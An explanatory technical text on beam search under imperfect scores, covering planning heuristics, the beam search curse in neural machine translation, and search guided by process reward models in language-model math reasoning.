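Enforced hill climbing commits to one partial plan at a time, while beam search keeps several. Beam search is common when the cost of the plan matters as well as whether it reaches the goal. It ranks partial plans by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, with the lowest total first.

In the following small tree, a plan can begin with A, B or C. The best plan begins with C, which looks worst.

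| First step (estimated total cost) | Second step (estimated total cost) | Actual cost of the finished plan |
|---|---|---|
| A (4) | A1 (9) | 10 |
| B (5) | B1 (6) | 13 |
| B (5) | B2 (8) | 12 |
| C (6) | C1 (7) | 8 |

A beam of width 1 follows A to A1 and returns a plan that costs 10. A beam of width 2 keeps A and B. It then compares A1 at 9, B1 at 6 and B2 at 8, discards A1, and returns a plan that costs 12. A beam of width 3 keeps all three first steps, then C1 along with B1 and B2, and finds the plan that costs 8.

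Widening the beam from 1 to 2 makes the search do more work and return a worse plan, even though every finished plan has an exact cost and the program correctly picks the cheaper of the two it finds. The problem is the estimates for unfinished plans. B1 looks seven units cheaper than it turns out to be, so it and B2 crowd out A1, whose estimate is nearly right. In *Beam Search: Faster and Monotonic*, Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022) call nodes like B1 and B2 cuckoo nodes, after the chicks that push other birds' eggs out of the nest. In machine translation, by contrast, wider beams can do harm because the score of the finished sentence is itself wrong.

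Widening the beam in beam search often produces a higher-cost solution. Lemons and colleagues ran beam search on 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 frame, at every width from 30 to 1,000. On average, 30% of the widths gave a higher-cost solution than the next smaller width, although cost fell overall as the width increased. Because the costs are exact, a user can run several widths and safely keep the lowest-cost plan.

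Their *monotonic beam search* makes that unnecessary. It numbers the places in the beam and fills them in order. Place 1 goes to the best child of the plan now in place 1. Place 2 goes to the best remaining child of the plans in places 1 and 2, and so on. A plan in a later place can therefore never push out the child of an earlier one. In the tree above, A1 takes place 1 and B1 takes place 2, so the search returns the plan that costs 10 at width 2, as it does at width 1. At width 3, C1 takes place 3 ahead of B2, and the search returns the plan that costs 8.

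The proof that a wider beam never does worse is an induction on this rule. What goes into each place depends only on that place and the ones before it, so a beam of width k + 1 contains everything that a beam of width k would have kept. Two details need care:

- Ordinary beam search stops at the first level where it finds a complete plan, and may miss a cheaper, longer one. The monotonic version continues until no partial plan has an estimate below the cost of the best plan found.
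- Two partial plans may lead to the same state, and the program normally drops one. The monotonic version never drops a plan because of a duplicate from a later place.

The guarantee also requires estimates that never exceed the true cost.

The drawback is that each place in the beam is filled from fewer candidates. In unit-cost 15-puzzles, monotonic search found longer solutions than ordinary beam search at the smallest widths and took more time, but the two converged as the beam widened. Pancake-sorting puzzles showed little or no penalty. *Trading Monotonicity for Cost in Beam Search*, by the same four researchers, again notes that the guarantee can raise solution cost and search time at small widths. Dead ends cause another problem, because once the first places in the beam are empty, they stay empty.

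A monotonic beam search can still fail to find a plan at a given width, so other researchers have added backtracking. Zhou and Hansen's beam-stack search (2005) returns systematically to the options it has discarded, while Furcy and Koenig's version (2005) returns first to those that depart least from the heuristic's ranking. In the tree above, a width-1 search that kept backtracking after its first plan would eventually try C and find the plan that costs 8. Backtracking through everything a narrow beam has discarded can take as long as an exhaustive search.

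A search sometimes does better when guided by an estimate of something other than the quantity the user wants to minimise. Lemons and colleagues also tried a 15-puzzle where moving tile number t has a cost of t. At a width of 100, beam search guided by estimated cost typically returned solutions about 25,500 steps long, with an average cost of 85,843. When guided by the estimated number of steps, with costs used mainly to break ties and compare finished solutions, it found solutions of 86 steps with an average cost of 622. They suspect that short solutions tend to have low costs, but they do not fully understand why the cost estimate did so badly.

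### Heuristics written by language models

The delete-ignoring heuristic works for any domain, but it misses facts about particular ones, such as spanners wearing out. Researchers have recently had large language models write a heuristic for each domain. Corrêa and colleagues gave a model a domain description and two sample problems, and asked it 25 times for a heuristic in Python. They ran greedy best-first search with each heuristic on training problems and kept the one that solved the most.

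Heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 larger test problems in eight domains, compared with 243 for FF's heuristic in the same planner and 120 for an unguided search. In Spanner, R1's heuristic solved 70 of 90 problems, while FF's solved 30, no more than the unguided search. But in Floortile, R1's heuristic solved 4 problems and FF's solved 10.

Between 8.5% and 64.5% of the heuristic programs crashed on every training problem, depending on the model that wrote them. Yet every plan the planner returned was valid, because the planner applies only legal actions and checks the goal separately. A bad heuristic can slow the planner or leave it without a plan, both of which are easy to notice, but it cannot make the planner accept a wrong plan.

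This protection disappears if a planner treats an estimate of zero as proof of success. In most domains the delete-ignoring estimate is zero only at the goal. Hoffmann found an exception in PSR, a domain about restoring power to a faulty electricity network, where the simplification can relax the goal itself, so that a state that does not satisfy the goal gets an estimate of zero. The goal test also does not measure cost, so the width-2 beam above returns a valid plan that costs 12 without any sign that one costing 8 exists.

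In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) go further and ask for heuristics that need no search. They call a heuristic *direct* if every non-goal state that hill climbing could reach from the start, by any series of strict improvements, has a successor with a strictly lower estimate. Hill climbing with such a heuristic never gets stuck. The delete-ignoring heuristic is not direct on the transport problem, because after the vehicle picks up parcel 1, neither of the next states has an estimate below 4.

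Their program looks for this kind of failure. It follows every series of improving steps until it finds a state with no better successor, then sends the language model that state, its estimate and its successors' estimates. The model then writes a new heuristic. Across ten domains, with three runs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 3.4 attempts to produce a heuristic that passed on all the training problems, while the earlier method used a fixed 25. Evaluating the candidates took about 11 minutes per domain, down from 206 hours of processor time. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, took the most attempts, about nine per run.

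Every solvable problem has a direct heuristic, since the true distance to the goal is itself direct, but finding that distance is as hard as solving the problem. The gain comes from writing one program for a whole domain and reusing it. According to Pereira and colleagues, the heuristics remained direct on virtually all of the much larger test problems. The check on the training problems was not a full proof, because it stopped after 30 seconds per problem and counted a heuristic as direct if it had found no failure by then. If the check misses a flaw, hill climbing can stop short of the goal, and the goal test will detect this.

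## Machine translation: beam search that does better by missing its optimum

A planner can check whether a finished plan reaches the goal, but a translation program has no such test, so it returns the highest-scoring sentence it has found, even if the score is wrong. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne found that for more than half of their test sentences, the translation with the highest possible score contained no words, and that beam search gave good translations only because it failed to find that optimum.

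### Scoring a translation

A neural translation model builds a sentence from left to right out of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the translation so far. One of the tokens is a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker. Programs usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

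log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the translation. This sum is the measured score. A probability below 1 has a negative logarithm, so every added token lowers the score.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the highest-scoring English translation of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, first with no restriction and then at several fixed lengths:

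| Length in tokens | Highest-scoring translation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the empty translation has a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and the 12-token translation about 1 in 15,000, so the empty one is more than five times as probable.

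### An exact search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Stahlberg and Byrne could still find the best one, because a partial translation that already scores too low can never recover. Their method works like this:

1. Run beam search, and take the score of its translation as the score to beat.
2. Extend a partial translation one token at a time, trying the end marker first, and follow each branch to its end before starting another.
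3. Abandon a branch as soon as its score falls below the score to beat.
4. Whenever a complete translation has a higher score, make that the new score to beat. Stop when no branches remain.

The method tries the end marker first, so it scores the empty translation almost immediately. That score is often hard to beat, which lets the search abandon most other branches early.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search with an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences from a news test set. They measured quality with BLEU, a standard automatic measure that runs from 0 to 100. BLEU computes what proportion of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a human reference translation. It combines the four proportions into one score and lowers that score if the output is shorter than the reference. Because BLEU compares wording and not meaning, it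 can give a good paraphrase a low score. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) say in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* that newer measures that use neural networks agree better with human judgements, but an empty translation is worthless whichever measure is used.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
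| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Beam search never returned an empty translation, so every sentence with an empty optimum counts as one of its search errors. Most of its errors were helpful, because it missed a non-empty optimum in only 6% of sentences. An end marker with a probability of 1 in 2,700 would seldom rank among the ten most probable first tokens, so a narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step. Even a beam width of 100, which took ten times as long, left search errors in 53.6% of sentences.

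The optimum was empty more often for longer source sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. In three other translation networks, it was empty for between 26% and 48% of the sentences. The network with the 26% rate was larger and also translated better, with a BLEU of 31.7 under beam search.

### The beam search curse

An exact search is equivalent to a beam of unlimited width, so translation quality has to collapse at some point as the beam widens. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) had already reported the start of this decline. In older statistical systems, a wider beam typically gave better translations, with diminishing returns. In neural systems for eight language pairs, quality almost always peaked and then declined. The best width ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). Quality declined mainly because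 wider beams gave shorter translations.

Researchers call this the *beam search curse*. Meister and colleagues measured a steep drop in BLEU on 1,000 sentences that a model translated from English to French. The score was 36.4 at a beam width of 5, 36.3 at 10, 32.8 at 100 and 14.7 at 500.

### Fixing the length

Stahlberg and Byrne next tested how much of the problem was due to length alone. Constraining length slows the exact search, because ruling out the empty translation lowers the score to beat, so the program can abandon fewer branches. They dropped any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, so these results cover only part of the test set.

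One constraint required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. On 73.0% of the test set, this produced a cluster of translations 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The constraint ruled out the empty translation but didn't change how the score ranked the others, so the search still tended to return short ones.

The other experiments covered 48.3% of the test set:

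| Search | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, same length as the beam's translation | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam, width 10, score divided by length | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, score divided by length | 36.4 | 1.03 |

These sentences are much easier than the full set, on which the same beam search scores 30.3 BLEU and unconstrained exact search only 2.1. Scores on these sentences can therefore be compared only with one another.

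Exact search does no worse than beam search when the length of the translation is fixed. At the length of the beam search translation, the two score the same, which suggests that the model ranks translations of equal length reasonably well and makes mistakes mainly when it compares different lengths. At the length of the reference translation, exact search scores 0.9 points higher, but in everyday use there is no reference to take the length from.

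Dividing a translation's score by its length (*length normalisation*) recovers 9.2 of the 9.8 points that exact search loses. Stahlberg and Byrne emphasise the remaining 0.6 points and conclude that normalisation leaves the fundamental problem in place. Their table supports this only weakly, since normalisation lowers the result of beam search by about as much. Koehn and Knowles provide better evidence. With normalisation, the best beam widths in their tests rose to between 30 and 50, but quality still fell at larger widths.

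### Explanations for the bad optimum

*Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) describes two explanations from earlier work. One is a length bias that arises because the model's token probabilities must add up to 1 at each step. If each of 30 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a billion. An end marker with a probability of one in a million at the first step then makes the empty translation a thousand times as probable as the good one. The model assigns the end marker's probability without computing how improbable each complete alternative will be.

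The other explanation is poor calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities don't match how often its outputs are correct. If human translators leave far fewer than 1 in 2,700 headlines blank, the model in the Thai example gives the empty translation too much probability.

Neither explanation says why beam search should work so well. Meister and colleagues propose that it adds a useful preference of its own. They define the *surprisal* of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. Then they subtract a penalty from the usual score:

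log P(y | x) − λ Σ (uₜ − mₜ)²

Here uₜ is the surprisal of the token at step t, mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the highest-scoring translation is the one exact search finds. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any departure from the most probable next token, and the highest-scoring translation is the one greedy search finds. A similar formula for sets of translations reproduces beam search.

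This result is nearly a tautology, since a big enough penalty on non-greedy steps will reproduce greedy search. The substantial claim is that the penalty spreads surprisal more evenly over the sentence, and that people prefer such sentences. Cognitive scientists call the idea that people have this preference the *uniform information density* hypothesis. One piece of evidence is that English speakers often insert an optional "that" before a clause, which spreads the information over one more word. The empty translation is an extreme case of unevenness. For the Thai headline, its only token has a surprisal of 7.91, while the 12-token translation averages about 0.8 per token.

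Meister and colleagues also tried penalties that target uneven surprisal more directly, such as the sum of the squared surprisals. For the headline, this penalty would be 7.91², or about 63, for the empty translation, but could be as low as 12 × 0.8², or about 8, for the full one. A λ of 0.05 could then reverse their ranking. In the English–French test, penalties like this kept BLEU above 35 at a beam width of 500, where plain beam search fell to 14.7. BLEU was also higher when surprisal was more even.

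The differences between the penalties' results weaken this explanation. The two that measure evenness most directly, by the variance of surprisal and by the difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, did worst. The more successful ones also penalise high surprisal itself. They may work simply because they deter the search from taking one very improbable step, such as ending the sentence immediately, whether or not readers prefer even text.

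### Tasks with one right answer

If neural networks were generally unable to score text, wider beams should harm results in every task. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) tested two kinds of model, across 90 languages, on producing the right form of a word. For example, given the German *Bruder* and the instruction "genitive plural", a model should produce *Brüder*.

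Wider beams hardly changed accuracy. One model, a Transformer (also the standard network design in translation), had an accuracy of 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with beam widths of 10 and 100 and with exact search. Its optimum was never the empty string, and even greedy search missed the optimum in fewer than 1% of cases. The accuracy of the other model, a neural version of a hidden Markov model, fell slightly from 86.03% with greedy search to 85.60% with exact search.

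The Transformer assigned its best answer a typical probability of 54% and the empty string about 0.14%. The empty string was more probable here than for the Thai headline, but it did no damage because a single answer had more than half of the probability, whereas a translation model has to divide the probability among many acceptable wordings.

Forster and colleagues thought that this ambiguity might explain the curse, as might a shortage of training data. They had only 56 training examples for Zarma, a West African language, and the hidden Markov model's optimum was empty for 81% of the test words. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found more support for ambiguity. They used the same network design for translation and for grammar correction, where a sentence has fewer acceptable corrections than it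 has translations. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction levelled off after 10. Even at a width of 500, beam search missed the optimum for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, but in grammar correction it always found it at widths above 10.

Yoshida and colleagues show that when an input has enough valid outputs, even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be useless. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally common bad outputs, such as a blank. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below 1/3. A longer text, such as the abstract of a scientific paper, might have 2^100 good translations, and ε would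 have to be below 8 × 10⁻³⁰ for each of them to be more probable than a bad output.

In this example the model is perfectly calibrated, and the mistake is to treat the probability of one exact wording as a measure of its quality. One of Yoshida and colleagues' measurements fits this argument, though they do not claim that real models are perfect. As the source sentences got longer, their Chinese–English model gave the empty translation less probability, yet the empty translation was the optimum more often. So the probability of each full translation must have fallen even faster.

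Stahlberg and Kumar therefore changed the score by training a model to give each possible next token its own probability of being a valid continuation, rather than making the tokens share a total probability of 1. Several correct tokens can then all have probabilities near 1. For English to German, this raised the BLEU of exact search from 15.6 to 37.2, while the BLEU of beam search with a width of 4 changed little, from 39.4 to 38.9. They also built artificial language pairs with controlled ambiguity. As ambiguity rose, the standard model's optimum got much worse relative to its beam-search output, while the new model's optimum declined far less.

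Beam search still gave the best English–German result, a BLEU of 39.8, with a different setting of the same training method. That is 2.6 points higher than exact search achieved with the setting that repaired the optimum.

### Decoding in current language models

The translation experiments used models that are small by today's standards. Those in *Jam or Cream First?* had 121 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, and found that its optimum was an empty response for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. The optimum was empty less often for Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), versions of LLaMA trained further on complete answers to instructions.

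The extra training reduced the problem, but the two models had other bad optima. Alpaca's optimum was a placeholder for "no output" in another 46 cases, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. When the original LLaMA's optimum was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single right answer, as the ambiguity explanation predicts. These models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

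Practitioners mostly avoid searching hard for the most probable text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a beam width of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient, and notes that sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, is now more common for open-ended text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and considers it less suitable for dialogue and stories. Beam search may not help at all when it ranks reasoning steps by the probability the model assigns them. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit at any width tested.

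Translation researchers still work around the beam search curse. Hirak and colleagues tested NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, on 124 target languages. They tried only beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7, because earlier studies had found very wide beams ineffective. The best width varied considerably between languages, so a single default is unlikely to suit them all.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* draws a number of candidates from the model, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity, instead of searching for the most probable output. BLEU can serve as the similarity measure. A thousand samples for the Thai headline would have about a 30% chance of including an empty translation, but the method wouldn't select it, because it shares no words with the other candidates. Ambiguity does less harm than in a search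 for the most probable output, since good translations with similar wording raise one another's average similarity instead of dividing the probability. In 2022, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar noted growing interest in the method, although most translation systems still looked for high-probability outputs. The method also relies on a measured score, the average similarity, and more candidates give it more chances to select one that the similarity measure overrates.

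## Language-model reasoning: beam search guided by a learned step scorer

A language model often solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps. Beam search can build such solutions, but it needs a score for the unfinished ones. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *step scorer*, which reads the problem and a partial solution and outputs a rating. Researchers call this scorer a process reward model, or PRM. The rating estimates whether the reasoning is sound, whereas the score in machine translation was only the probability of a sentence.

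### How a step scorer learns

Some step scorers estimate whether the latest step is correct, while others estimate how likely the language model is to reach the right answer from that point. The two can disagree because a correct step may not help the model reach the answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a search that used a scorer of step correctness and always took the highest-rated of eight candidate steps. This search did only slightly better than picking one of eight finished solutions, and the paper recommends guiding search with scorers that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer instead.

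Early step scorers were trained on labels that people wrote for each step, which is expensive. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained one on a public set of such labels and found its errors easy to exploit, even without a search over steps. They suspected a mismatch between the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, and their own, which came from PaLM 2.

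A step scorer can be trained on automatic labels. The language model completes each partial solution many times, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six of 16 do, the label is 0.375. *R-PRM* (2025) notes that this method needs a lot of computation and introduces bias and noise. For example, a model can reach the right answer by luck after a wrong step, and a weak model can fail to finish a solution that began well.

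### Searching over steps

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, apply beam search to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The language model proposes K/b next steps for each of the b partial solutions in the beam, and the program keeps the b best of the K candidates. This produces b finished solutions, and another rule has to choose one. The possible next steps in a piece of reasoning can't all be listed, unlike the tokens in a translation program's vocabulary, so the search is limited to the steps the language model proposes.

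*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that the scorer has to rank both different continuations of the same partial solution and entirely different lines of reasoning. A scorer could rank continuations well and still rate everything in one approach too highly.

### The bias of the maximum

Even if a scorer's errors average zero, the top rating among many candidates tends to be too high, which is the regressional Goodhart effect again. The size of this effect is easy to bound when the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let M be the largest of m errors. For any positive t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all m errors, because M is one of them. Each term in that sum averages e^(t²s²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most m·e^(t²s²/2). The exponential curve bends upwards, which means that e raised to t times the average of M cannot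 exceed the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms gives

average of M ≤ (ln m)/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln m)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln m). The bias grows slowly but without limit as the pool grows.

Dalal and colleagues apply this to a pool of n candidates in which one is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong. The correct candidate's true quality is higher by D. Its score has no bias, since it is a single draw, but the best score among the wrong candidates is too high by about s√(2 ln(n − 1)). Setting this bias equal to D and solving for n gives the largest pool at which they predict that search will help:

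n = 1 + exp(D²/2s²)

If D/s = 1, the limit is 1 + e^0.5, or about 2.6 candidates. If D/s = 2.33, it is about 16. Dalal and colleagues sample k continuations for each of k partial solutions, so a beam of width k has k² candidates to choose from. A limit of 16 allows a width of 4, but a limit of 2.6 allows only a width of 1, which means no search. Raising D/s to 3 would allow 91 candidates. The limit grows exponentially with the square of D/s, so a slightly better scorer considerably extends the useful range of search.

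The formula is too pessimistic as a threshold for harm. The bound s√(2 ln m) is loose for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bias of 2.33s, while the true average is 1.74s. At D/s = 2.33, the average bias does not reach D until the pool holds about 60 candidates. Dalal and colleagues call their limit conservative because a beam keeps several candidates and a real pool may contain more than one correct step.

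Search also does not become harmful when the bias exceeds D. With D/s = 1 and 16 candidates, six times the supposed limit, the correct candidate still gets the top score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. The success rate falls as the pool grows because, in the model, only one candidate is correct however large the pool is. But a language model that proposes correct steps half the time would put about eight of them in a pool of 16.

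### One search with two scores

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared scores from a trained step scorer with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, averaged over the tokens. Lower perplexity counts as better. The table gives accuracy without search and at width 4.

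| Language model | Perplexity | Trained step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% → 71.4% (+0.1) | 71.7% → 75.1% (+3.4) |
| Llama | 59.7% → 54.3% (−5.4) | 59.2% → 65.4% (+6.2) |
| Mistral | 42.4% → 38.5% (−3.9) | 42.3% → 51.2% (+8.9) |

The search helped all three models with one score and none with the other, but the individual changes are less certain. Assuming the two accuracies in each cell are independent, the declines are 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors and the gains are about two. A subject-by-subject comparison might be more precise.

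The experiment does not test the formula, because nobody measured D/s. Dalal and colleagues infer a low ratio for perplexity because search did not help, and a ratio of at least 2.33 for the step scorer because accuracy was highest at width 4. The formula predicts the perplexity result for any ratio below about 1.48. They say neither D nor s can be observed directly and suggest estimating the ratio from questions with known answers, but they report no such estimate for their own experiment.

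They also saw no decline at width 4 with the trained scorer, so they did not observe the turning point that the theory predicts for it. Wider beams would have taken too long, since one run at width 4 for one subject took about a week on a single processor.

Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare beam widths 1 and 2 on a small sample or check how far apart the top two scores usually are. For Mistral on biology questions, with perplexity as the score, the gap between the top two scores was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one case, a wrong partial solution beat a correct one by 0.009.

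### Random noise and systematic bias

The bias of the maximum arises even when a scorer does not favor any particular kind of mistake. A real scorer may also have a *systematic bias*, repeatedly giving high ratings to the same kind of bad step. The two biases have very different effects as the search widens.

Suppose half of the steps a language model proposes are correct, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. In the first case, the scorer's errors are random, with D/s = 1. In the second, the scorer ranks every correct step above every ordinary wrong one, but gives the top score to an unusual kind of wrong step that makes up 1% of proposals. The table shows the chance that the program keeps a correct step in each case.

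| Candidates | Random noise only | Exact, except for the 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 90% |
| 16 | 86% | 85% |
| 64 | 92% | 53% |
| 256 | 95% | 8% |

With random noise of this kind, a step with a higher score is always more likely to be correct. A larger pool has a higher top score, so enlarging the pool always helps. In the second case, steps scored just below the top are the most likely to be correct, and a pool of 256 contains at least one of the overrated steps 92% of the time. The first scorer makes far more mistakes on small pools, but it is the only one of the two that is safe to use in a wide search.

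Perplexity probably has a systematic bias, since text can be predictable whether or not its reasoning is sound. Such a bias would explain a real decline for Llama and Mistral better than independent noise does.

Snell and colleagues saw systematic errors when they ran beam search on 500 competition problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others returned solutions of only one or two steps. The researchers also compared beam search with best-of-n, which draws n complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search did clearly better at small budgets but often did worse at large ones.

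The results also depended on the problem's difficulty. On easy problems, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On moderately hard ones, it consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest, neither method made much progress. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is already mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features the scorer has learned. On harder problems, the language model seldom finds a correct solution unaided, so guidance can help more. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem used to judge difficulty.

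They also tried a lookahead search, which writes a few more steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worst for the same amount of compute, which they attribute to stronger exploitation of the scorer. The result is weak evidence for that explanation, because looking three steps ahead takes four times as much compute per candidate, so the search can consider only a quarter as many.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

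Yu and colleagues compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes many independent solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

With a single finished solution, guided search beat repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search guided by the step scorer led by more than 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Yu and colleagues also tested a scorer that learns only from whether each finished solution was right. On MATH, repeated sampling caught up with search guided by that scorer at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

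Guided search had an advantage in this comparison because it sampled eight candidate steps for each one it kept, and so used more computation per finished solution. Its coverage still rose as it kept more partial solutions, but more slowly. Sampling more candidates without keeping more was worse and sometimes lowered coverage.

However, coverage is a generous measure for repeated sampling. Independent attempts vary more than solutions that share a beginning, but in most uses someone still has to pick out the correct one. Coverage equals accuracy only when a reliable checker exists, as in formal theorem proving.

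To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. With the outcome-trained scorer, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the search dropped every valid partial solution at some step. In the rest, the language model had not proposed a valid one. The label is imperfect because a flawed partial solution can still lead to the right answer by luck.

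One of their remedies was to select partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores. This increased the share of selections that kept at least one valid candidate by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MATH, even a nearly uniform random choice worked better than taking the top scores. A uniform choice doesn't use the scores, so its advantage must come from selecting more varied candidates, since the eight highest-scoring ones are often all wrong at once.

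The outcome depends on the scorer, and newer scorers may do better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) kept the beam width at 4 and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each partial solution. With 12 continuations, its new scorer beat an outcome-trained scorer by 4.9% on two sets of problems. A third scorer, trained on automatically generated step labels, did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

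### Errors far from the answer

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several search methods on 23 problem sets, using one 7-billion-parameter model and the step scorer that the model's developers trained for it.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 finished solutions | 72.7% | 82 |
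| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

*Monte Carlo tree search* repeatedly completes partial solutions and returns to those whose completions scored well. Neither it nor beam search differed significantly from best-of-8, though both used more computation. Monte Carlo tree search appeared to do worse than best-of-8 because of one multiple-choice set, on which it scored 31.7% against 74.0%. Without that set, their averages would be 73.0% and 72.6%, respectively. Greedy best-first search, which the planner FF uses as a fallback, produced a finished answer only about half the time.

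At least one of the eight finished solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, so the scorer missed some correct solutions that the language model had found. More candidates per step did not help a search that kept only the best step, which solved 71.6% of problems with six candidates and 71.2% with 20.

Cinquin and colleagues found that the scorer's ratings had a correlation with the correctness of the final answer of about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They take this as a sign that the scorer judges early steps badly. But even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the outcome less well at earlier steps, because more of the solution is still unwritten. Whatever the cause, beam search has to discard some partial solutions early, when the ratings are least informative, and it cannot recover them later.

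Longer solutions give the search more chances to fail. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps one partial solution fails at a step if the language model proposes no viable continuation, or if a non-viable one outscores all the viable ones. The search has to avoid both failures at every step to succeed, so the chances of surviving each step multiply. If each step carries a 5% risk of failure, a search survives ten steps 60% of the time and 30 steps 21% of the time.

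Sampling more candidates makes the first kind of failure less likely, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might be selected because of a scoring error. A beam of width w is safer than a single path because the search loses every viable candidate only if at least w non-viable ones outscore all of them.

The paper's proof assumes that the scorer's noise and bias shrink or stay level as a solution progresses, and the total risk of failure grows only because there are more steps at which to fail. This differs from the claim in the abstract that non-viable partial solutions become more likely to get spuriously high scores as depth increases. The results apply less to models that notice and correct their own mistakes, because a partial solution that contains an error may still be viable for them.

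A scorer's small errors can also accumulate without any single fatal step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program writes a random sequence of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and must avoid *c*. An exact scorer would make it choose *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the scorer instead overrates any sequence ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise exact. The program then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. In a sequence of 10,000 letters, this gives about 5,240 *a*'s instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations.

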